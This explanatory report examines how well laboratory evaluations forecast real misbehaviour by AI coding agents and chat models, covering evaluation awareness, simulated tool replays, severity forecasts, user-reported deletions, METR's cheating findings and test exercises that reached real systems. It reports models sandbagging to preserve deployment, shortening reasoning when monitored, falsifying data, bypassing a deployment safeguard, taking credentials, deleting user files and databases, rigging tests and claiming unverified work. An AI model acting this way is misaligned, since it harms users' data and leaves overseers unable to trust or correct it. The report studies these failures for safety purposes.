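If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the laboratory rate is too low, and the size of the error depends on which measure of awareness is relevant. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it takes the situation as real and in 0.5% when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test as often as GPT-5.2 states that suspicion in scheming tests and in real use, the laboratory rate would be 1.6% and the field rate 2.0%, which differ by a factor of 1.25. Using GPT-5.2's detection rates instead, the laboratory rate would be 0.5% and the field rate 1.9%, which differ by a factor of 3.8.

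Most of the evidence suggests that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that associate stated awareness with more refusals and inflated safety scores. Bharadwaj summarises work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that stated awareness is more common in newer open-weight models and inflates their measured safety. A newer model could therefore look safer than an older one while actually being less safe, because it is better at spotting tests.

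A model can also behave worse in a test. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if real consequences seem absent. This may have affected the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, in which GPT-6 Astra had a 12% rate of outside attacks. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly judged to be fake, the 12% would overstate how often it would attack real ones. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra did this, and it notes that other developers' models have mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation.

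The direction of the distortion can also depend on the purpose the model infers for the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A single awareness rate can therefore combine two opposite biases that partly cancel.

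Some changes in behaviour may be strategic and others not. *A framework for eval awareness* distinguishes a general tendency to act differently when observed, which people share, from "evaluation gaming", in which a model acts to get a better result. Gaming can make a model look less capable as well as more aligned. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark model, in which the model called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment.

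### GPT-6 Astra and unstated awareness

Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release in September 2026. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, it did so in 50.6%. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an earlier model because the model stated awareness of being tested so often.

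Astra's stated awareness of being tested can't easily explain its good results. In one of Apollo's tasks, a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra cheated as often as Sol whenever it took the task for real, and never when it suspected a test, it would have had to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. That is about twice the highest rate at which it stated such a suspicion across Apollo's tests. Either Astra is better on this task, or it recognises many more tests than it mentions.

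The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without any written reasoning, and that it sometimes shortens its chain of thought disproportionately after learning that a monitor is present. Transformer infers that Astra's true rate of awareness may be higher than the stated rate. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* argues more generally that monitoring a model's output will systematically miss awareness that the model acts on but doesn't express.

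The same doubt affects apparent successes in training. One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests pushes a model to falsify a log. Between a late stage of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming on this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its metagaming.

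Replaying real tasks doesn't prevent test awareness in Astra either. When OpenAI had Astra redo coding tasks from its own staff, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had shown awareness. Stated awareness is therefore an unlikely explanation for Astra's lower rate, but this comparison can't rule out awareness that Astra didn't state.

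### If a model suspects tests everywhere

A high rate of awareness doesn't necessarily distort a test's results. Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, argues that models expecting evaluations all the time are "not that bad" as long as they can't distinguish tests from real use. The model would then be as suspicious with users as it is in tests, so A_field would equal A_test in the formula, and the distortion would vanish even if suspicion changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

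This doesn't hold for GPT-5.2 on traditional tests, which its detector distinguished from real use almost perfectly. The argument is a better defence of replayed chats, which the detector flagged as tests about as often as it flagged real use.

Equal average rates of suspicion in tests and deployment can still hide a problem. The essay *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* describes a hypothetical misaligned model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is confident that a situation is real. It could pass every test without recognising any of them, then misbehave in the few real situations with details that are very hard to fake. If such situations made up 1% of high-stakes use, they would barely change the average rate of suspicion.

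The model might also behave differently depending on whether it thinks anyone is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that infers from a sensitive setting that its actions are less likely to be logged. OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts would be unlikely to detect this, since they exclude Temporary Chats and ChatGPT Enterprise.

The essay on deployment awareness also describes a strategy that doesn't require the model to recognize tests, in which it misbehaves at random in one interaction out of 10,000. Such a model would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, and would then fail about 100 times in every million real interactions. Awareness does not distort the measured rate in this case, because the underlying rate is the same in testing and deployment. A replay of 200,000 conversations would be expected to contain about 20 failures.

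## How are misbehaviour rates forecast for coding agents?

OpenAI can replay a chat with little more than the old messages, because the new model only has to write a reply. A coding agent also makes *tool calls*, which are commands that software outside the model carries out. Each result affects what the agent does next, and one task can involve hundreds of calls. Williams and colleagues therefore chose coding agents as a stress test of deployment simulation.

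### Why an unreleased model can't use the real systems

Suppose an engineer asked an agent in March to find out why a nightly backup kept failing. The agent read the backup script and the server's logs, then restarted a service. To replay the task in April with an unreleased model, OpenAI would need the script as it was in March, the logs from that night and a server with the same fault. Recreating all of this exactly can be impractical, and a forecast needs tens of thousands of tasks.

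Connecting the new model to the engineer's live systems would avoid the reconstruction, but a model that tends to delete data or leak secrets would then do so during the test. OpenAI wants to find such tendencies before the model can cause harm.

Crude simulations of the tools would bias the forecast. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, for instance by looking for a way around the obstacle. A simulated server that rejected too many commands could therefore make a model look more reckless than it is, and one that accepted every command could hide this misbehaviour.

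### Simulating the tools with a second model

Williams and colleagues use a second language model, the tool simulator, to write the response that each tool call would have produced. Without further information the simulator would have to guess, so they give it four aids:

- **The original transcript.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. For a similar call, it can work out a plausible one. It can also reproduce failures from the original run, such as a service that was briefly down.
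- **The code as it stood.** The simulator has a sealed copy of the project from the time of the task, including files that the engineer had not yet saved to the project's history. It can run commands there and return the real output, as long as they don't need the network.
- **Past tool calls and responses.** A searchable database of results from other conversations shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
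- **Read-only connections.** The simulator can look things up in live services but can't change them.

In the backup example, the simulator could copy the March logs from the transcript and run the script in the sealed copy. If the new model tried to delete old backups from cloud storage, the simulator would write a plausible confirmation without deleting anything, and the attempt would be recorded for a grader to label.

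The transcript helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is how a new kind of misbehaviour is likely to begin. Read-only connections have a similar weakness. After a simulated deletion, the live service would still contain the files, so the simulator would have to keep track of the deletion itself.

### Can a judge pick out the real run?

To test the simulator's realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model the start of a task and two endings in random order, one real and one replayed, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the replay for the real run 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, where 50% would mean it was guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

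The 11.6% shows that the judge could spot a poor simulation. But GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistake that it would make itself. OpenAI has since used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. This judge mistook the replay for the real thing less often, 42% of the time in OpenAI's test for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% in its test for GPT-6 Astra. The drop could reflect a better judge, a weaker simulation or both.

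To compare rates, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay a random sample of about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, drawn from those for which they had the full state of the code. For each category of misbehaviour, the rate in the replays was similar to the rate in real internal use. The same kind of comparison revealed the ChatGPT simulator's worst errors, so the match is encouraging. But this is the easiest case, since a model replaying tasks from its own traffic will often make tool calls whose real results are in the transcript. The match is also weak evidence about serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI put at 0.01% of tasks for GPT-5.4, or about 12 cases in 120,000 tasks.

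### OpenAI's severity levels

OpenAI's monitor gives the replayed part of each task a category and a severity level from 0 to 4. Nearly all flags are at levels 1 and 2, which cover lesser faults such as overstated confidence. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and level 4 covers conduct that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI's examples of level 3 include deleting cloud data, disabling monitoring, disguising actions to get past security controls, and uploading code, credentials or personal data to unapproved services.

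OpenAI attributes most misalignment in coding to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat any action as allowed unless the user has explicitly forbidden it. In one replay that the monitor rated level 3, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

The severity of some level 3 cases is more debatable. In another replay, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch (a separate copy of the code). A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to permit an exception. The user had asked for the deployment but had not mentioned changing the safeguard.

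The monitor is much more reliable on clear cases than on borderline ones. OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 real staff transcripts that its reviewers had placed at level 3, and it rated them level 3 or higher in 97.6% of the runs. On 63 transcripts that the reviewers considered borderline, it did so in only 69%. If borderline cases are also common in ordinary traffic, a slightly stricter or looser monitor could change the level 3 rate considerably.

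### Three forecasts

OpenAI has published forecasts for coding agents alongside three releases in 2026. For each release, two models redid the same staff tasks with the same simulated tools and monitor.

| New model | Forecast published | Level 3 rate of new model | Level 3 rate of older model | How often the judge took the replay for the real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.01% | 0.01% (GPT-5.4) | 47.5% |
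| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | 0.25% in one category alone | Lower (GPT-5.5) | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.063%, including any level 4 | 0.135% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42.6% |

The rates are per task, but the monitor labels only the agent's final turn, which is everything it does after the user's last message. If a task has several rounds of instructions, the rate excludes any misbehaviour in the earlier turns.

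OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would show slightly more misalignment than GPT-5.4, nearly all of it low severity. The increases included treating existing work as its own, ignoring the user's limits on which code to change, and acting when the user had only asked a question.

In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 and advised users to supervise it, especially on long tasks. The headline number comes from a chart in which Transformer read the longest bar as 0.00251, or about 1 task in 400. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz identifies that bar as covering only one category of level 3 actions, circumventing restrictions.

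OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Whether 1 in 400 is low depends on how many tasks people run. An engineer who gave Sol 20 tasks a day would encounter such an action about once every 20 working days. Mowshowitz also calls the figure something of a lower bound because users don't always discover what happened, but the monitor doesn't rely on users noticing. His stronger objection is that the monitor checks the model's written reasoning for misalignment, so it could miss harmful conduct that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

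The Astra forecast has the clearest numbers. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, and neither model received a level 4 flag. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, although Astra received more flags for searching for credentials.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few serious flags. If the flags are independent, the counts are compatible with a true fall of about 30% to 70%. Some fall is very likely, since equally risky models would rarely produce a split as uneven as 34 to 73. The forecast is much weaker for particular kinds of serious misbehaviour, because 34 flags across 11 categories average about three each.

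Some of the fall could also come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour, since Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol does. This matters less for a deleted database, which a monitor can often recognise from the action itself, than for a false claim about finished work. The drop in level 3 flags is therefore probably more reliable than the drop in deception at lower levels.

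### Why Sol has two different rates

Sol's rate was 0.25% for one category in June and 0.135% for all categories together in September. OpenAI does not explain the difference in the Astra card, but several possible explanations can be checked against what it has published.

Chance in the September sample is not enough to explain the drop. At a true rate of 0.251%, the 54,218 tasks would have produced about 136 flags, but there were only 73. OpenAI's increase from 6 categories to 11 can't explain it either, because more categories should have raised the total if they had any effect.

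The two forecasts used different tasks. For the June forecast, OpenAI took the beginnings of tasks from staff use of GPT-5.5 and of an almost finished version of Sol. The September tasks came from several models, and OpenAI kept only those with at least one tool call and a recoverable conversation and files. A task that Sol had begun may already have contained a workaround, which would make further overreach more likely.

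The way misbehaviour is measured may also have changed. OpenAI warned with the Sol forecast that its severity levels were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, and in September it called the levels only "similar" to previous ones. It also cautions that figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Any of these changes could plausibly explain a twofold difference, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

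Rates from different cards are therefore not directly comparable. Some of the 25-fold difference between GPT-5.5's 0.01% from April and Sol's 0.25% from June could come from the new severity levels. The comparison within each card is sounder, because differences in tasks, tools and monitor affect both models.

### Staff tasks and outside users

All three forecasts are based on tasks from OpenAI's employees. For each one, OpenAI cautions that the results mainly reflect risk inside the company and do not directly measure safety for outside users.

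The rate for outside users could be higher or lower. OpenAI suspects that Sol's overreach comes partly from its persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely, and it has seen stronger effects when the system prompt stresses persistence. Customers who use lower settings might see fewer problems. But outside users bring unfamiliar tools and codebases, and some of them can't read the code that the agent writes. They may also give vaguer instructions, which create more opportunities for overreach by a model that assumes it may do anything it hasn't been told not to do.

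The nearest thing to a check on a forecast comes from OpenAI's internal use of Sol before its public release. Monitoring of staff's real tasks showed increases in misbehaviour over GPT-5.5 "of similar magnitude" to those in the replays. This supports the predicted change, at least for staff, but OpenAI gave no rates, so the forecast's error factor can't be calculated.

Monitoring of real use also gives a rough absolute rate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, a rate of at most about 0.01%. Many of these were deliberate tests by staff, and none reached the highest severity level. If "moderate" corresponds to level 3, the rate is consistent with the 0.01% that OpenAI's replays gave for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though the models and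 the monitor may have differed.

OpenAI has not published a check of any of these forecasts against outside use. It may now have the data for one, because with the launch of Astra it extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use in which the model calls tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring system parallels the internal one. The company could apply the same severity levels to a random sample of that traffic and compare the result with Astra's 0.063%. Without such a sample, the public evidence from outside use consists mostly of users' reports of deleted data and altered tests, which can't give a rate because the total number of tasks is unknown.

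## Did laboratory rates anticipate the deleted data and altered tests that users reported?

Two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, it warned that the model took severe, unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. Within days of the release, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that Sol had wiped their files and databases. OpenAI had therefore foreseen this kind of failure, and probably that it would become more common. OpenAI also called such failures rare, but that is hard to check because it hasn't published how often Sol destroyed data in outside use. The frequency of altered tests is even harder to check, because users often don't notice them.

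### The evidence OpenAI had in June

OpenAI gave its warning in the preview card of 26 June 2026, when only a small group of approved partners could use Sol. Besides the forecast from replayed staff tasks, the card reports a test of accidental data loss. The agent must finish a coding task without overwriting the user's changes, which testers have planted in the workspace. Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. If these scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote protected data in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. The cheaper models in Sol's family did worse, with 0.81 for Terra and 0.73 for Luna.

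OpenAI described Sol as still strong on this test, noting that it tied GPT-5.5 at 0.44 when a run counted only if the agent solved the task and preserved the data. But OpenAI may have tested the two models under different conditions. It had evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting, whereas it trained GPT-5.6 to take care without them. If GPT-5.5's 0.88 includes the extra instructions, the test compared the two products as OpenAI shipped them. That is the comparison users would care about, but it can't show which model is more careful without the instructions.

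One incident from staff use closely resembles what users later described. An employee authorised Sol to delete virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server) 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-deleted working copies of code. It stopped after the employee objected and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone.

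There was also some reason to doubt the increase. OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 does, and cautioned that this makes destructive behaviour easier to observe without necessarily making it more common. The monitor behind the forecast relies on that reasoning, so some of the extra flags could have appeared because the behaviour was easier to see. The overwriting test is less affected by this problem if testers score it by what happened to the files. Both measures got worse, and they have different weaknesses, which makes a real increase more likely.

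Before the general release, Mowshowitz wrote that Sol's willingness to override users' restrictions was worrying for practical purposes. He noted that Micah Carroll of OpenAI had also called the coding results concerning.

### Lost files and a lost database

OpenAI released Sol to everyone on 9 July. The next day Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup OthersideAI, lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's documents and settings. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), he was using Codex in Ultra mode for a cleanup task when a review subagent, a second copy of the model working on part of the job, ran a command to delete the whole directory. He stopped the command before it finished.

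Two developers reported losses soon afterwards (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested and passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live production database after Sol "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that a program's parts work together, and they often empty a database first. Lemos had asked only for a little test data to use on his own computer, according to a Chinese account of the deletions, *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026).

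On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, explained the deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly occurred when users had given Codex full access to the computer and turned off its protections. The model tried to point HOME, a setting that stores the location of the home directory, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This can happen if the new value applies only to the command that sets it, because a later command to delete whatever HOME points to would then remove the user's own files.

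This explanation fits Shumer's case and possibly Kudish's. It doesn't fit Lemos's, in which the model ran the wrong tests on the wrong database.

The table sets OpenAI's warnings beside the reports.

| OpenAI's warning in June | What followed in July | How well the warning held up |
|---|---|---|
| Sol tends to assume it may do anything the user hasn't forbidden | Kudish and Lemos described steps they hadn't requested | Right in kind |
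| Sol can be careless with destructive actions, as with the three wrong machines | Subagents deleted the wrong folder, and Sol emptied a live database | Right in kind |
| Severe unrequested actions are more common than with GPT-5.5 | OpenAI saw a similar rise in its staff's use; outside users' reports give no rate | Supported for staff only |
| Absolute rates are low | OpenAI said the deletions happened "extremely rarely" and gave no number | Unconfirmed |
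| Users should supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks | Shumer stopped the deletion after losing most of the directory | Sensible, but too slow for a single fast command |

OpenAI described the home directory deletions as "an honest mistake", which makes the second row less certain than it looks. When a model gets a path wrong, its reasoning may contain nothing incriminating for the monitor to find. The monitor might still flag the deletion, because OpenAI counts carelessness with destructive commands as misaligned. But mistakes and deliberate overstepping are different failures, and a new model could improve on one while getting worse on the other. OpenAI's 0.25% forecast for Sol covered circumventing restrictions, which is closer to deliberate overstepping.

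Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the July release also introduced Ultra mode, in which Sol delegates work to submodels. Two of the three accounts involve a subagent that deleted the wrong thing. If the staff tasks behind the forecast included little delegation, replaying them would have missed a new way for the same damage to happen.

### Earlier deletions and what tests covered

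The risk to users' home directories was known before July. Willison (2025) quotes a case from December 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a command to delete three project folders but added "~/", shorthand for the user's entire home directory, at the end. In March 2026, a Codex user on OpenAI's forum reported losing files from the project folder, the desktop and several other folders while running GPT-5.4 with full access (*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*). A misplaced backslash in a script that GPT-5.3 Codex wrote to clear temporary folders erased the contents of another user's drive, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*.

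OpenAI's overwriting test predates GPT-5.6, but it would have predicted these cases poorly. It measures whether an agent preserves changes planted in its workspace, and the agents in these cases deleted files far outside theirs. A model could get a perfect score and still make errors with badly formed paths.

The most widely discussed earlier case involved Replit, a company whose agent builds software for people who may not write code. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to freeze all changes. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Developers' published tests at the time rarely covered this sort of accident. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published two months earlier, has sections on reward hacking, malicious coding and instructions planted by attackers,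 but none on accidental deletion. Even if a developer had measured the underlying model's deletion rate, the rate for Replit's agent could have been different, because the agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. Vaughan (2026), in *The Nine-Second Database Deletion*, a post on a blog about Codex, traces the steps from an analysis by the security company NeuralTrust:

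1. The agent hit a credential error in the staging environment, the copy of a system where developers try out changes.
2. Instead of reporting the error, it searched the code for another way in.
3. It found an access token that somebody had created for managing web domains and left in a file.
4. The token gave unrestricted access, including to production, and the agent used it.

The overwriting test doesn't cover this either. The closest laboratory measure is OpenAI's count of tasks in which an agent uses credentials without authorisation, and OpenAI's example of that behaviour resembles the PocketOS case. When a staff member's job couldn't read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine to get the job running. But OpenAI's rates cover only its own models, and they don't measure what happens when a stray token gives an agent access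 to everything.

### Permissions, instructions and backups

In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) argues that the common factor in the Sol deletions was full access without a sandbox, and that no reported deletion occurred with the sandbox or approval prompts in place. This goes further than Sottiaux, who said only that the deletions "most commonly" happened that way. The same pattern would appear if Sol tried to delete home directories equally often in every mode, because a sandbox blocks the command and leaves the user with no loss to report. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the sandbox works, but very weak evidence about how often the model attempts something destructive.

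For a forecast, this means that the rate of lost data depends on two quantities:

rate of lost data = share of tasks run without protection × rate of destructive commands in those tasks

Replays estimate something close to the second, but only for the permissions and habits of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI would need its own usage records to estimate the first. The June card doesn't break its forecast down by permission mode, so a user couldn't have used it to work out how much riskier full access was.

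The product also changed after the complaints. Sottiaux said that OpenAI would update the developer message (standing instructions that Codex gives the model), steer users towards safer settings and add safeguards, as Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports. Updating the developer message partly reverses the decision to rely on training without extra cautious instructions. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 on 6 August, Codex kept the July version of Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Most of the added protection in those weeks therefore probably came from changes around the model. Checking the June forecast would require traffic from the first days after release, because later traffic would show fewer losses from much the same model.

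Instructions seem to matter less than permissions. OpenAI's diagnosis is that its models treat an action as allowed unless the user clearly forbids it. This implies that explicit prohibitions should help, and they may do so on average. But Lemkin had declared a freeze, and the agent at PocketOS had been told to work only in staging. Neither agent was Sol, so these cases don't refute the diagnosis, but they do show that a clear prohibition doesn't always work.

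The harm from each deletion depended on backups. Kudish restored his files from backups, and Lemos had made a manual copy of his database an hour before the deletion. The head of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, recovered it from internal disaster backups that Railway doesn't advertise. A count of permanent losses would therefore largely miss these cases.

### Why a low rate and many complaints can both be true

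In OpenAI's September replays, the monitor flagged Sol at level 3 or above in 0.135% of staff tasks. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 1,350 flags. A million tasks isn't many for a popular tool, since OpenAI's staff alone did tens of millions of coding runs in five months. If 100,000 people each gave Sol ten tasks, roughly 1,340 of them would see at least one such action, and the other nearly 99% might reasonably think the complaints were exaggerated.

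Most of those flags wouldn't be for deletions, and most deletions wouldn't become public. The shares below are invented to illustrate how quickly the numbers shrink.

| Stage | Assumed share of the previous stage | Number per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 0.135% of tasks | 1,350 |
| Flags that involve destroyed data | 1 in 10 | 135 |
| Cases the user can't easily undo | 1 in 5 | 27 |
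| Cases the user posts about | 1 in 9 | 3 |

Three public accounts would fit OpenAI's rate. They would fit a rate ten times higher equally well if only 1 in 90 users posted, and a much lower rate if Codex ran tens of millions of tasks that week. The reports therefore don't show that OpenAI was wrong to call the rates low. They also don't support its phrase "extremely rarely", because OpenAI gave no count of deletions or tasks with it.

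Publicity makes the incidents seem more frequent. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, according to one of the articles in the incident database. The incident lists also count losses differently. The database has separate records for Shumer's loss and Lemos's, while the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) puts the losses of several developers into a single entry.

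Complaints about later models don't give a rate either. In the GitHub issue *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage to a server. OpenAI had forecast in September that GPT-6 Astra, a different model in the same series, would take about half as many severe actions as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the complaint were about Astra, one user's account of one server couldn't show whether the rate of severe actions had halved or doubled.

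### How laboratories measure altered tests

Programmers check code with tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. An agent that must make the tests pass can cheat by changing a test, or by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Both are forms of reward hacking. An altered test is harder to notice than a deleted folder because it makes broken code appear to work.

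Laboratories provoke cheating with coding tasks that have no honest solution. A well-behaved agent reports that it can't do the job, and a cheating one finds a way to make the tests pass. Like other tests that provoke failure, these tasks don't measure how often users put a model in that position. The laboratory figures can also be wrong. Anthropic published incorrect numbers for its impossible-tasks test in the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It published the correct ones in August, in a document about a newer model, and fixed the original card in September.

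OpenAI runs impossible coding tasks too, and found two reasons to be cautious about them. First, Sol reasoned about scoring far more often on these tasks than in replays of real use, so some of the cheating might be a response to an obvious test. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly if it believes it is in a toy environment. Second, a monitor that read only the chain of thought missed some cases. In these, Sol noticed that its tools weren't working but often treated the fault as temporary or planned to be open about it, and its final answer then sometimes presented unverified work as complete. A monitor has to read the answer as well to catch this, and a lower measured rate could simply mean that the dishonesty appeared in the reply instead of the reasoning.

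### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

The strongest outside evidence on cheating comes from METR, a non-profit. It gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from minutes to a day, and estimates the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task rules out.

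METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same software, but it gave no figure. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

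| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which implies that Sol cheated in every usable attempt at them. The cheating was therefore concentrated in the longest and hardest work, which an average over all tasks would hide. Users who give Sol short, easy jobs should expect much less cheating than METR saw, while those who leave it alone with a week's work might see more than the average suggests.

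METR also thinks its prompts and the exact wording of its task instructions can affect the rate. Its tasks have hidden tests and a definite score, which makes cheating unusually tempting, although plenty of ordinary programming also ends when the tests pass. METR was mainly measuring capability, and its finding is better suited to comparing models than to forecasting how often customers will get rigged results.

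OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. The results reassured METR somewhat, because a company that detects and reports obvious cheating would be more likely to notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a falling cheating rate in the laboratory isn't necessarily good news, and checking it would require access to the developer's internal systems.

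### Faked results in real work

OpenAI says that when it monitored its own staff's real coding sessions, it observed Sol cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. In one case, Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When the user challenged this, Sol found that the script assigned the known target as the answer, which is the same as writing code to return what a test expects.

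So laboratory tests did anticipate the kinds of misbehaviour users reported. METR's result agrees in direction with OpenAI's forecast of more severe misbehaviour from Sol in coding, and with the rise OpenAI saw when its staff used the model. But OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations predicted 30% fewer false claims of completed work than with GPT-5.5. The two forecasts could both be right, because chat and long coding tasks create different opportunities to fake something. A developer who published only the chat forecast would have misled programmers.

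The rate of altered tests is much harder to assess than the rate of deletions. METR published no cheating rate, and its tasks aren't a sample of what users do. The rates of low-severity flags in OpenAI's replays don't help much, because they mix faked results with minor overconfidence. Counting edits to test files in real sessions would include legitimate changes, since programmers often ask an agent to update tests when the program's intended behaviour changes. To tell a legitimate edit from a dishonest one, a grader would have to know what the user asked for, what the agent changed and what it said about the change.

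## Why did testing give no warning of Anthropic's 2026 security incidents?

OpenAI had measured the kinds of failure that Sol's users later reported, but Anthropic had no comparable measurement for its 2026 security incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. These incidents happened in testing, not while customers were using Claude, so they don't count towards a field rate, but they still did harm. In one case, a model downloaded a company's user data and deleted an account.

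### Four exercises that reached real organisations

In each case Anthropic was running a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on a target machine. An outside partner built all four exercises, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies it as Irregular. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access to the real internet. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards against hacking that it builds into its released models, as is standard in such tests. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

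| Model | How the exercise went wrong | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the internet early on and kept calling it a simulation | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to solve the exercise, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | In the worst run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
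| An internal research model | Its target machine shut down after 24 hours, and it went looking for the target elsewhere | It broke into one outside organisation's systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and a fault stopped it from ending the task | It took over an outside system and read one person's personal information |

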